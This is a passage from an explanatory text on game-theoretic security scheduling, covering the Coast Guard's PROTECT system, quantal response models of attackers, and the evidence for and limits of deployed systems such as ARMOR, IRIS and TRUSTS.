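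Korzhyk and colleagues identify pairs of this kind with the air marshal problem. This is compatible with the claim that ERASER-C was correct for the out-and-back tours in IRIS if no two offices can cover the same flight. The problem then splits into a separate group of tours for each office, and the marshals within each group are interchangeable, which makes it easy to solve. It becomes hard when offices share flights or tours grow longer, and the domestic network would require longer tours.

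## Coast Guard patrols and attackers who make errors

Coast Guard boats, like air marshals, protect targets by travelling, so a port's patrol plan must also consist of routes. The Coast Guard has too few boats to keep one permanently at any of a port's important sites. In April 2011 it began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), another program from the University of Southern California group. Unlike ARMOR and IRIS, which assume an attacker who always picks his best target, PROTECT allows for one who makes errors.

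### Patrol areas and closed walks

The designers first treated every target in the port as a separate stop and let a boat go from each one to almost any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and ignored that a crew can watch several neighbouring targets at once. As Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT*, it also looked like micromanagement of the boat crews. They therefore combined neighbouring targets into patrol areas, nine of them in the published Boston tests. The attacker still chooses a single target.

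In each area the crew carries out one of several activities. The shortest is passing by, and longer activities give a better chance of catching an attacker. The Coast Guard had previously treated a patrol point as either covered or not covered, and it redefined its activities while working on the model.

A patrol is a closed walk, meaning a sequence of adjacent areas that starts and ends at the base, and it must fit within a time limit. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) gives a sample schedule in which a boat leaves the base in area 1 at 3 p.m., goes through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way. The crew carries out activity C in area 5 on the way out and activity A there on the way back.

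Each activity has an effectiveness, the probability that it defeats an attack on a target in the area. The payoff for a patrolled target is an average over defeated and successful attacks, as with the airport checkpoints that can miss a car. A target's coverage is the average effectiveness at that target of all the patrols in the plan, weighted by their probabilities.

Risk analysts from a contracted company set the payoffs from estimates of economic damage, injuries and deaths. The designers made the Boston game zero-sum for simplicity, because separate payoffs for the attacker would have required more information. The Coast Guard proposed to relax the assumption later.

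### Removing redundant patrols

The number of possible patrols grows very quickly with the time limit, but many of them are interchangeable. In a three-area example from Shieh and colleagues, area 1 (the base) contains targets 1 and 2, area 2 contains target 3, and area 3 contains target 4. Crews can do a quick or a thorough activity. The table groups six patrols by the best activity in each area and shows the defender's payoff for an attack on each target.

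| Best activity in each area | Patrols | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 quick, area 2 quick | 1 | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| Area 1 thorough, area 2 quick | 3 | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| Areas 1, 2 and 3 quick | 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

The second row stands for three patrols because the crew can do the thorough activity at the base when leaving, when returning, or both. The third row stands for two because the boat can visit areas 2 and 3 in either order. PROTECT merges the patrols in each row into one option. It then drops the first row, because the second is at least as good for the defender whatever the attacker does, which reduces the original six patrols to two options.

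Merging is possible because the model counts only the best activity in each area. An and colleagues justify this by arguing that a patrol may last only an hour, and that passing an area ten minutes after a thorough activity there adds little. But it also means that the order of visits doesn't affect the payoffs. The model therefore leaves out an attacker who waits for the boat to leave an area and then strikes, and the designers list real-time surveillance as future work.

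PROTECT prunes patrols without first listing them all. With a limit of 100 minutes and a shortest activity of ten, no patrol can include more than ten areas, so the program starts with combinations of ten areas. It checks that each combination has a route that fits the time limit, then moves on to fewer areas with better activities. It stops when every area in every combination of a given size has the best activity, because visiting fewer areas could then only reduce protection. At a 90-minute limit, the longest the full version could handle, listing every patrol used 540 MB of memory and took 30 seconds, while the pruned version used 20 MB and took 11 seconds.

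Once the program has the best probabilities for the pruned options, it draws an option using them, then randomly picks a route that fits the option and a starting time. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test and asked whether the program had a fault. The program was working correctly. With one patrol a day and 24 possible starting hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of never being picked in 60 days, so about two unused hours are normal.

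### Quantal response

A perfectly rational attacker strikes the best target even if it is only slightly better than the next. Quantal response is a model of an attacker who picks better targets more often but makes errors, and who makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. If A(t) is his expected payoff from target t, the probability that he attacks it is

q(t) = e^(λA(t)) / Σ_s e^(λA(s))

where the sum runs over all targets s. The parameter λ sets how sensitive he is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target.

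Under the earlier plan that guards the terminal four days in five, an attack on the terminal is worth 2 to the attacker and an attack on the substation is worth 3.2.

| λ | Probability that he attacks the substation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 86% |
| 4 | 99% |

Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the scale of the payoffs is known. In Boston, the attacker's payoffs ranged from −5 to 10.

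The defender now maximizes her average payoff over all targets, weighted by the attacker's probability of choosing each one. In the terminal and substation game with λ = 1.5, she should cover the terminal with a probability of about 0.735, compared with 5/7 (about 0.714) against a perfectly rational attacker. She then expects to lose 2.65 if he attacks the terminal and 2.94 if he attacks the substation. He picks the substation 61% of the time, so her expected loss is 2.83, only slightly below the 2.86 she would expect to lose with 5/7 coverage. A perfectly rational attacker would always choose the substation, which would raise her expected loss to 2.94. The adjusted plan is better as long as the attacker's λ is below about 3.1.

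Finding this plan for a whole port is hard because the attacker's probabilities and the defender's payoffs both change with the coverages, which makes the problem nonlinear. PROTECT uses an algorithm called PASAQ, which picks a payoff and checks whether any plan can reach it. PASAQ then tries a higher payoff if a plan can and a lower one if none can, halving the remaining range each time. To make each check manageable, it replaces the curves in the formula with short straight segments. Shorter segments and more checks bring the answer as close to the true optimum as the user wants.

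### How λ came to be 1.5

With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 concentrates on a single target and an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour advised the designers to consider a broad range of λ, and the designers settled on 0.5 to 4. They computed the best plan for each of a set of assumed values, then calculated each plan's average performance against attackers whose real λ was equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The plan built for λ = 1.5 had the highest average.

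The value of λ is therefore a hedge across the range, and nobody estimated it from the behaviour of real attackers. Shieh and colleagues call the choice a complex issue and leave it for future work.

The evidence that people behave like this comes from an online game. Players saw eight gates, three guards, all the payoffs and the exact probability that each gate had a guard, and then chose a gate to attack. They started with $8, won or lost ten cents a point, and earned about $14.10 on average. An and colleagues tested plans from five algorithms on seven sets of payoffs, with 40 players for each. The quantal response plan did better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker on all seven sets, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

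COBRA, a plan that allows for small mistakes and imperfect observation, also did worse than the quantal response plan on all seven, though the difference was significant on only three. A plan based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, came closest to the quantal response plan and did about equally well on four. These results support quantal response as a model of people playing for small sums with complete information. Terrorists who spend months on one attack may make fewer errors, or different ones.

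### Simulations with noise

The designers also compared plans by simulation, using Boston's payoffs and attackers whose λ ran from 0 to 6. A plan that picked patrols at random did well when the attacker also chose at random, but quickly got worse as λ rose. The plan built for λ = 1.5 did better than the plan built for a perfectly rational attacker at every λ from 0.5 to 4. It cannot do better at every λ, because in a zero-sum game no plan does better against a perfectly rational attacker than the plan built for that attacker.

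Shieh and colleagues then added three kinds of noise, averaging 200 random samples each time.

| Kind of noise | What varied | Plan for λ = 1.5 | Plan for a perfectly rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The attacker misjudged each coverage by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Improved | Little change, or worse |
| Execution | The real coverage differed from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Worse, but ahead at every λ tested | Worse by more |
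| Payoffs | Random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5, in the attacker's payoffs | Improved, and ahead | Improved |

Observation noise can improve the defender's result because it sometimes leads the attacker to a target where the defender loses less. Suppose the defender loses 2 if one target is attacked and 1 if another is. An attacker who overestimates the guard on the first may switch to the second, which reduces the defender's loss by 1. If he underestimates it, he attacks the first, as he would have done anyway. The plan for a perfectly rational attacker gains nothing from such errors because it makes the defender's loss the same at several targets, and a misjudgement only moves the attacker among them.

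That evenness is a weakness when crews miss patrols. If several targets are tied and the coverage of each can go wrong, at least one is likely to get too little. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in a magazine article also titled *PROTECT*, specify that the simulated attacker responds to the coverage with the errors included.

The effect appears on a small scale in the terminal and substation game. Suppose each coverage is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability, and a perfectly rational attacker sees the actual coverage. The defender then loses 3.36 on average with 5/7 coverage at the terminal and 3.29 with 0.735. Without errors, the first plan was better against this attacker. The order reverses because a missed patrol leads to a larger loss at the terminal, where the second plan puts slightly more coverage.

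Noise in the attacker's payoffs helps the defender because a zero-sum plan already prepares for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. An attacker with slightly different goals will sometimes choose a target where an attack does less damage. However, the test varied only the attacker's payoffs, not the Coast Guard's estimates of its own losses. If the risk analysts had undervalued a site, both plans would have guarded it too little.

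All of these simulated attackers also follow the quantal response formula, so the comparison tests the plan against a wrong λ and noise, but not against an attacker who chooses in some other way. The next section examines evidence from outside the model, including patrol records and a mock-attacker team's assessment from Boston.

### If the attacker doesn't watch

Both plans assume that the attacker learns, at least roughly, how likely each target is to be covered. Patrol boats are easy to watch, but surveillance takes time and may expose him, and air marshals work undercover. An attacker who skips surveillance chooses a target without knowing these probabilities.

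In a zero-sum game such as Boston's, an attacker who hasn't watched the patrols cannot do the defender more harm than one who has. Her greatest expected loss under a fixed plan is the loss at the attacker's best target, and one who hasn't watched can at worst choose that target by luck. Under the plan with 0.735 at the terminal, she loses at most 2.94 on average, whatever the attacker knows.

When the two sides value targets differently, the defender can lose the advantage of moving first. In the earlier example, if the attacker who wants headlines can't see the odds, the defender can't steer him to the substation, and her expected loss rises from about 2 to 2.86.

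Her own plan is practically the same in both cases. Korzhyk and colleagues, extending a 2010 conference paper led by Zhengyu Yin, explain why this is common. When the players move at the same time, the defender's equilibrium plans are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. Suppose that some committed plan left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could instead start from a plan that holds him to the minimum, then remove just enough cover from the targets he preferred under the committed plan to make them his favourites again. Those targets would still have more cover than under the committed plan, so she would be better off, and the committed plan could not have been the best.

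The argument requires that the defender can remove cover from one target without changing the others. Korzhyk and colleagues say that port patrols meet this condition. PROTECT's routes fit it less well, because passing through an area counts as an activity, and in the sample schedules every boat that reaches area 9 passes through areas 5, 6 and 8. This makes no difference in Boston, where the payoffs are zero-sum, because the two kinds of plan coincide under such payoffs whatever the routes.

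Air marshals don't meet the condition because they must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Each cell shows the payoff if the target is guarded, then the payoff if it is not.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
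| **Attacker** | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In this game the defender needs to know whether the attacker is watching. She wants him to attack target 1. If he is watching, she guards targets 1 and 2 half the time. Each is then worth 3.5 to him, he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking target 1, and she gets 9.5. If he isn't watching, she has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, which he never attacks, so she always guards targets 1 and 2. He expects this and attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

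Such cases are rare when the attacker strikes only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack and guards who each had to cover two or three targets, the Stackelberg plan failed to be a Nash plan in fewer than 6% of games in most settings, and in none when there were many possible schedules. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed in many games, even when each guard covered a single target. A defender who expects the attacker to watch may guard a very sensitive site to send him elsewhere, even if a guard there would barely reduce the damage from an attack. An attacker who isn't watching will attack that site anyway, so the guard would do more good at another target. PROTECT allows for only one attack at a time, and its designers leave coordinated attacks to later versions.

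For cases where it matters whether the attacker sees the defender's plan, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker sees the plan with some probability and otherwise chooses without it. If a Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan, it remains an equilibrium plan in the larger game whatever that probability is. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, addresses how to solve such games.

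### If the attacker breaks ties against the defender

Boston's game is zero-sum, so assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour has no effect. Bulinski and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if none of the attacker's other best replies would leave the defender worse off, and they note that every strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable.

Their theorem shows that when payoffs are drawn at random, a best plan that requires randomizing is almost always unstable. The proof divides the leader's possible plans into regions according to the follower's best reply. Within a region the leader's payoff is linear, so the best plan lies at a corner. A corner that mixes several actions must also touch another region, which gives the follower another equally good reply. The leader's payoffs from the two replies are separate random sums, so the probability that they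 are equal is zero. The difference is also seldom small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best plan is mixed and the worse reply lowers her payoff by less than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to security games, because it assumes that every entry in the leader's payoff table is drawn independently. In a security game, all patrols that leave a target unguarded give the defender the same payoff for an attack there. The theorem's conclusion that the best plan is unique can therefore fail. If the defender in the four-target example has two guards who can each cover any single target, she should cover target 1 two-thirds of the time and target 2 always. She can spend the remaining third of a guard's time on target 3 or target 4 without changing the result. The instability remains, however, because the attacker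 is indifferent between target 1, which gives the defender about 9.67, and target 2, which gives her −2.

Shifting the odds slightly, as in the earlier plan that covers the terminal with probability 0.51, removes the tie but leaves little margin. The headline-seeking attacker gives up only 0.2 by choosing the terminal, and if he does so by misjudgement or out of spite, the defender's expected loss rises from 2.04 to 4.9. If she covered the terminal with probability 0.6, he would give up 2 by making the same choice and her expected loss from it would fall to 4, but her expected loss when he attacks the substation would rise to 2.4.

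Sometimes no such adjustment exists. Bulinski and colleagues point out that limits on what guards can do may prevent the defender from breaking a tie, and grouping targets into patrol areas can create such a limit. Suppose two berths share an area, a third site lies elsewhere, and a single boat can be in only one of the two places. The attacker gains 10 from any successful attack, while the defender loses 4 at the first berth and 10 at the second berth or the third site. If the boat divides its time equally, the attacker expects to gain 5 from any of the three targets. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he attacks the first berth, and the defender's expected loss is 2. He could do equally well by attacking the second berth, and her expected loss would then be 5. Changing how the boat divides its time cannot make him prefer one berth to the other, because the boat covers either both berths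 or neither.

Boston's zero-sum payoffs rule this out, but the Coast Guard's proposal to relax them would make it possible. A quantal response plan would cope better because it doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties. At equal odds, the formula predicts that the attacker chooses each of the three targets a third of the time, so the defender's expected loss is 4.

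## Evidence that the deployed systems help

The strongest field evidence for game-based patrol schedules comes from ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. The evidence for the airport, air marshal and port systems is weaker, consisting of laboratory games, before-and-after records, simulations and users' opinions. Kraus (2016), in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, describes the Metro system, TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), as the only one of these systems that researchers had truly evaluated in the field. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, took part in that evaluation.

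### Ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

Metro passengers had to buy a ticket, but many stations had no barrier to stop them from boarding without one. Patrols moved through the system, checking tickets and fining evaders. In TRUSTS, the transit police commit to random patrols, and passengers decide whether to pay.

The first schedules broke down in use because trains ran late and officers stopped to help lost travellers, make arrests or deal with medical emergencies. The researchers rebuilt the model as a Markov decision process, a way of planning under uncertainty that specifies a next move for every situation a patrol might be in. An and Tambe explain in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* that officers carried the new schedules on smartphones, which updated them after an interruption.

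*AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that researchers compared the revised schedules with the status quo over 21 days in 2013, and that the game-based patrols caught significantly more fare evaders. According to Kraus, the competing schedules came from a random scheduler, and officers improved them using their knowledge of the situation that day. The game-based schedules therefore beat a mixture of chance and human judgement, which is harder than beating chance alone.

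The trial measured how many fare evaders the patrols caught. Few passengers could have learned within 21 days that the odds of an inspection had changed, so the result shows that the patrols were better at finding evaders, not that fewer people evaded fares. It is also weak evidence about terrorists, who are few and plan for much longer than someone deciding whether to buy a ticket. The handling of interruptions is most likely to carry over to port and airport patrols, since boat crews and airport police also get called away.

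The same project tested patrols against theft and other crime at 14 stations. Two teams of two officers covered seven stations each, in two-hour patrols over two days. The model gave the most coverage to two stations with many recorded crimes and to the stations next to them, because thieves who expect police at one station may move along the line. An and Tambe report five citations and two arrests but no figures for any other schedule, so it is unclear whether ordinary patrols would have done as well.

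### Why nobody has run such a trial against terrorists

Three weeks were enough on the Metro because people evade fares every day. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new schedule halves the rate. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a decade without one is 61% under the old schedule and 78% under the new one. Ten years without an attack would be very weak evidence of which schedule was better. Even if the new schedule stopped every attack, it would take about 60 years without one to rule out luck at the usual 5% level.

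Jain and colleagues considered a study that would alternate between the old and new methods over six months to a year. They decided against it because the number of attackers, the economy, world politics and passenger traffic would all have to stay constant. Attackers also respond to what they have seen over a long period, so if the police kept switching methods, attackers would react to a mixture of the two and the study would not show how they respond to either one.

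Deterrence is harder still to measure, because an attacker who gives up leaves no record, and one who goes elsewhere may appear only in another agency's files. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six aviation security measures in *Aviation Security* (2017). The TSA had data on how well its dog teams detected explosives, but none on whether they deterred anyone. GAO found that even the detection data had duplicate entries and errors in the results of covert tests. The TSA had no effectiveness data for air marshals, who cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015 and whose main purpose is deterrence.

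The agency has since tried to fill the gap. From 2018 to 2021 its analysts studied "threat shifting", the way attackers change their plans in response to security measures. A Stackelberg model has to assume such a response. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security also studied whether anyone could measure the deterrent effect of passenger-screening dog teams. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented. It reported in a follow-up note that officials used the studies when deciding on new measures, but gave no estimate of how much any measure deters.

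Poachers return repeatedly, so rangers can collect a month of attack reports and use them to revise their patrols. An and Tambe describe PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), which learns from poaching records where poachers are likely to strike and plans routes to cover those places.

Suppose rangers find 200 snares a month, and the number falls to 150 under a new patrol plan. Within a month or two, they could distinguish that drop from chance variation. They would still have to correct for the change in routes, since they find only the snares along the routes they patrol, but they would soon have enough records to test the correction. At an airport or port, if the police have set a terminal's payoff too low or the Coast Guard's λ of 1.5 doesn't fit real attackers, years may pass without any event that reveals the error.

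### People in the attacker's role

In laboratory games, paid players take the place of the missing attackers. In the online game with eight gates described in the previous section, the quantal response plan did better than one built for a perfectly rational attacker. Jain and colleagues also mention a laboratory test of ARMOR's scheduling method against human opponents. The schedules generally did very well, but the players departed from the model in predictable ways that a better method might exploit.

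The players in such games are not terrorists, but Kraus reports that allowing for an imperfectly rational attacker improved the defender's results whether novices or security experts played the attacker. The advantage is therefore less likely to come only from the players' inexperience.

Kraus's experiments outside security give more reason for caution, because programs that followed equilibrium strategies usually did badly in negotiations with people. In a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, the program never changed its proposal, which frustrated the human negotiators, and the talks often ended without agreement. In another game, people did better than the equilibrium programs, which made such selfish final offers that most players rejected them. Kraus suggests that equilibrium plans work better in security games because the attacker makes only one choice. This hypothesis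 fits a volunteer choosing a gate better than a group that spends months on surveillance, recruitment and preparation.

An and Tambe also question the standard model. They call it "clearly simplistic" to assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities or learns them by watching for a fixed period, because he may decide at any point to stop watching and attack.

### Checkpoint records from the airport

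By January 2009, officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Jain and colleagues compared the violations found at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR, up to the end of July 2007, with those found in 2008. The number of drug offences found rose from 4 to 30, and total violations also rose substantially. Because the earlier period was three months longer, the number of drug offences found per month rose about ninefold.

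The police record for January 2009 lists seven finds, all firearms. On one day officers found 22 guns, some loaded. Three of the seven entries are marked as leading to no arrest.

The number of checkpoints varied over these periods, and the researchers warn against drawing too many conclusions. Police would find more offences with more checkpoints, even badly placed ones. A rate per vehicle inspected would help separate the effect of placement from the effect of having more checkpoints, but the comparison uses raw counts.

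A rise in catches does not show that fewer offenders came to the airport. If ARMOR deterred people from bringing drugs or guns there, catches might eventually fall. Many of the drivers whom officers caught may never have studied the checkpoints, and a strategic model has no particular advantage against such drivers. Officers found weapons and drugs at the checkpoints, but the records don't show how much of the increase came from the choice of roads and times.

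Security officials spoke well of ARMOR. Erroll Southers, then assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of the system. In an outside study, transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such opinions are of little use for measuring the benefit.

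The researchers regard the continued use of ARMOR and IRIS as perhaps the best evidence of their merit. Continued use does show that the schedules were workable and saved staff a tedious job. It is weaker evidence that the systems improved security, because an agency that has seen no attacks before or after a change can't easily tell whether the change helped. Even less evidence is available for IRIS. The Federal Air Marshal Service told the researchers that the program had met its requirements in an internal evaluation, but disclosed no details.

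### Patrol records and mock attackers in Boston

Shieh and colleagues compared how often Coast Guard crews visited each part of Boston's port on each day of the week, before and after PROTECT. Under the old schedules, visits peaked on one day and fell sharply on another, a pattern an observer could have noticed. A valuable area might also get more visits than a less valuable one on some days and fewer on others, although their values hadn't changed.

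With PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. The researchers blurred the number of visits for security reasons, so the patterns are visible but their size is not. In the meantime, the Coast Guard had also merged its patrol areas into fewer, larger ones. The number of visits to a larger area varies less from day to day in relative terms, so some of the smoothing may come from the merger.

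These records are good evidence that PROTECT changed what the boats did. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model* covers the 60-day pilot. Crews exceeded every visit requirement without extra boat crews or hours on the water, and returned more often to the sites that the Coast Guard's own risk model rated highest. Knowing the schedule 60 days ahead also made it easier to plan rest, training and maintenance. The article first appeared in *Coast Guard Outlook* and quotes the admirals responsible, so it comes from supporters of the project.

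The Coast Guard also had a mock-attacker team, the Adversarial Perspective Team, assess the port from the viewpoint of someone with ties to al-Qaeda, considering that person's aims, skills and resources. The team concluded that the patrols were a more effective deterrent after PROTECT than before. Shieh and colleagues do not report the size of the improvement.

That verdict comes closer to measuring deterrence than any other evidence from the three counter-terrorism systems, but the team was not neutral. Its advice had helped persuade the designers to adopt the quantal response model. It had also given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol. Shieh and colleagues credit the improvement in patrols to both that guidance and PROTECT, and the assessment can't separate their effects.

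Crews filed no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, but began filing them afterwards. They may have found more illicit activity, or the new programme may have made them more careful to write things down. Port companies remarked that the Coast Guard "seems to be everywhere, all the time", although it had no additional boats. The Coast Guard judged the pilot a success, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the Coast Guard.

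### Simulated attacks

Jain and colleagues also used a computer to compare the game's schedule with a uniform one, which sends dog teams to every terminal with equal probability. They used the actual payoffs from ARMOR's canine program and measured the defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses his best target, averaged over four games with different payoffs.

| Schedule | Dog teams | Defender's average payoff |
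|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | −1.47 |
| Game-based | 3 | 1.11 |
| Game-based | 5 | 3.38 |
| Game-based | 6 | 4.41 |

In simulation, three dog teams on the game's schedule did better than six on a uniform one, because the attacker takes advantage of the time that uniformly scheduled teams spend at unimportant terminals.

A similar test for air marshals used a week of real flights in several groups of countries, but the payoffs and numbers of marshals were made up. On the largest set of flights, the uniform schedule achieved 81% of the payoff of the game's schedule. That percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. Suppose the game's schedule scores 10 and the uniform schedule 8.1. Adding 10 to all the defender's payoffs changes neither schedule, but the scores become 20 and 18.1, and 81% becomes 90.5%. The comparison of three dog teams with six doesn't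 have this problem, since adding a constant doesn't change which plan scores higher.

Both tests score the schedules using the same payoffs and the same kind of attacker that the program used to build the game-based schedule. That schedule can't score lower than the others, because it is by definition the one with the highest score under those assumptions. The tests therefore show how much the schedule gains if the model is right, which can be a large amount, but they can't show whether the model is right.

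In the terminal and substation example, the best plan guards the terminal with probability 5/7, and the expected loss is 2.86, against 5 when a fair coin decides which site to guard. If the modeller has swapped the two values, so that the substation is really worth 10 and the terminal 4, an attacker who knows the real values will strike the substation. The plan guards it with probability only 2/7, so the expected loss rises to 7.14, while the loss with the fair coin is still 5. An error this large is unlikely for two such different places, but a uniform schedule has the advantage of not depending on estimates.

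In another simulation, closer to the airport's old practice, Jain and colleagues compared the game's plan for one checkpoint on five roads with a fixed rotation and with random placement that never used the same road two days in a row. The simulated attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for repeated sequences. The game's plan had the highest average payoff over 100 trials because the attacker could exploit the other two with simple pattern recognition.

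This result is more informative than the comparison with a uniform schedule, but the researchers still invented the payoffs, drawing them at random between 1 and 10.

### What auditors and critics say about air marshals

In 2006, before IRIS existed, the Homeland Security Institute, a federally funded research centre, reviewed the air marshal service. It judged the general approach reasonable, but found that the service covered some types of flight less often than others and recommended more randomness in its schedules. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) adds that planners still scheduled international missions by hand, partly because they had to coordinate with foreign governments. The service adopted IRIS for these flights that October.

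Seven years later, GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) confirmed that the service was using IRIS on international flights. Its description suggests that IRIS played a smaller role than the model's designers intended. Officials met every quarter to decide what share of flights to cover for each country and airport, and reviewed those decisions monthly. After selecting flights, they used the program to make sure the pattern was unpredictable. On this account, officials' judgements about destinations largely determined coverage, as payoffs do in the model.

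GAO criticised an earlier stage, when the service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights. The service considered only its travel budget and staff numbers and tried to cover as many flights as possible, without considering risk. A good schedule for international flights can't correct a poor division. If headquarters ordered the team in the running example to spend half its time at the terminal and half at the substation, no randomizing within those halves would reduce the expected loss below 5.

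The service scored its own performance by how far it met its coverage targets in 11 categories of flight. The score can show whether marshals flew where planners wanted them, but not whether their presence changed what any attacker did.

The harshest official assessments of the Federal Air Marshal Service (FAMS) come from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), whose detailed findings are classified. The first audit, *FAMS' Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (2017), reached the conclusion stated in its title. DHS OIG (2018) then found that the service could not show how roughly $272 million of work on the ground contributed to the TSA's mission. The audit most relevant to IRIS, *FAMS' Contribution to International Flight Security is Questionable* (2018), examined whether marshals could stop someone from setting off a bomb in flight.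 The auditors reported vulnerabilities and identified $394 million that the government could put to better use.

Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reach a similar conclusion through cost-benefit analysis. They estimate that there are too few marshals to cover much more than 5% of flights, and argue that the programme would not be worth its cost even if marshals covered 20%.

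None of these reviews compares IRIS with another way of scheduling, and their criticism is mainly of what marshals can achieve. That matters to the model too, because a better schedule helps less when the guards are less effective. If the team in the running example can stop only one attack in ten at the place it guards, the best plan is to keep it at the terminal all the time. The expected loss is then 9, compared with 9.5 if a fair coin decides where the team goes. When the team always succeeds, the corresponding losses are 2.86 and 5. Similarly, if marshals can rarely stop a bomb, raising the chance that a marshal is aboard makes little difference to bombings, unless the attacker overestimates what marshals can do.

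### Which systems are still in use

Kraus wrote in 2016 that ARMOR was in use at Los Angeles airport and that PROTECT was scheduling patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. An and Tambe write that the aim was to extend PROTECT to ports nationwide, and that researchers had adapted it to protect ferries, including New York's Staten Island ferry. These descriptions come from people close to the projects and are about a decade old, so they don't show which systems are still running in 2026.

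Official confirmation for IRIS extends to May 2016, but the service has since changed how it chooses flights. From March 2018 it aimed to cover as many flights as possible carrying passengers who matched the TSA's intelligence-based screening rules, along with other risk-based priorities. It also stopped setting annual targets for the number of domestic and international flights to cover. In November 2020 officials told GAO that they were reviewing the approach again. GAO's account of these changes doesn't mention IRIS.

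The new priority does not fit well with a model that values flights by their routes, passenger numbers and destinations. A flight's importance now depends heavily on who has bought a ticket, which can change shortly before departure. A scheduler could still assign the remaining marshals at random, or raise a flight's payoff when a flagged passenger books, as IRIS allowed officers to do.

The service also assigns its marshals to other work. FEDagent's *TSA Not Assessing Risk When Sending Air Marshals to Border* describes an inspector general's report that faulted the TSA for sending marshals to the Mexican border without studying the effect on flight security. A plan computed for a given number of marshals becomes less reliable when some of them are elsewhere.

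As of July 2025, the U.S. Code requires the Federal Air Marshal Service to use a risk-based strategy when it divides resources between international and domestic flights. GAO had found in 2016 that the service lacked one. A Stackelberg model is one way to meet that requirement. Another would be to rank flights by risk and cover the riskiest, but an attacker who worked out the ranking could avoid the covered flights.

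## What the deployed models assume about isolation

The airport, air marshal and port systems all make the independence assumption, that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and how the defender guards it. In Jain and colleagues' airport example, the police lose the same amount from a successful attack on terminal 1 whether their guards were at terminal 2 or terminal 3. Without this assumption, the programs could not work from a list of each target's coverage alone.

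In the deployed systems, several other assumptions come with it:

- Damage stays at the target the attacker strikes.
- The way the defender places the guards doesn't change what any target is worth.
- The attacker strikes one target at a time.
- A guard protects only the place where the guard stands.
- Each layer of security has its own game.
- One defender controls all the guards.

A security game built this way is an isolated model. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) points out that the deployed models mostly treat the site they protect as a separate system, although it is part of a larger one. Airports, ports and power networks are counterexamples to every item on the list. An isolated model also leaves out an attacker who gets in at one target and moves on to another, which a later section covers.

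### A substation that feeds the terminal

On the night of 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London that supplied part of Heathrow Airport. The cause was a fault, most likely moisture inside the equipment, and not an attack. Heathrow's two other supply points kept working. But the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, explains that the failed supply fed systems the whole airport needed. The airport closed, and more guards in the terminals would not have prevented this. Engineers did not restore power to every terminal until about eleven the next morning.

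Suppose that in the running example the substation feeds the terminal, and a successful attack on the substation brings down the terminal with probability 0.5. The substation's intrinsic worth, the loss from its failure alone, is still 4. Its effective value also includes the expected loss at the terminal, so it is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. A successful attack on the terminal still causes a loss of 10 and does not harm the substation.

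| Plan | Coverage of terminal | Expected loss, attack on terminal | Expected loss, attack on substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated plan | 5/7 | 2.86 | 6.43 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Corrected plan | 10/19 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

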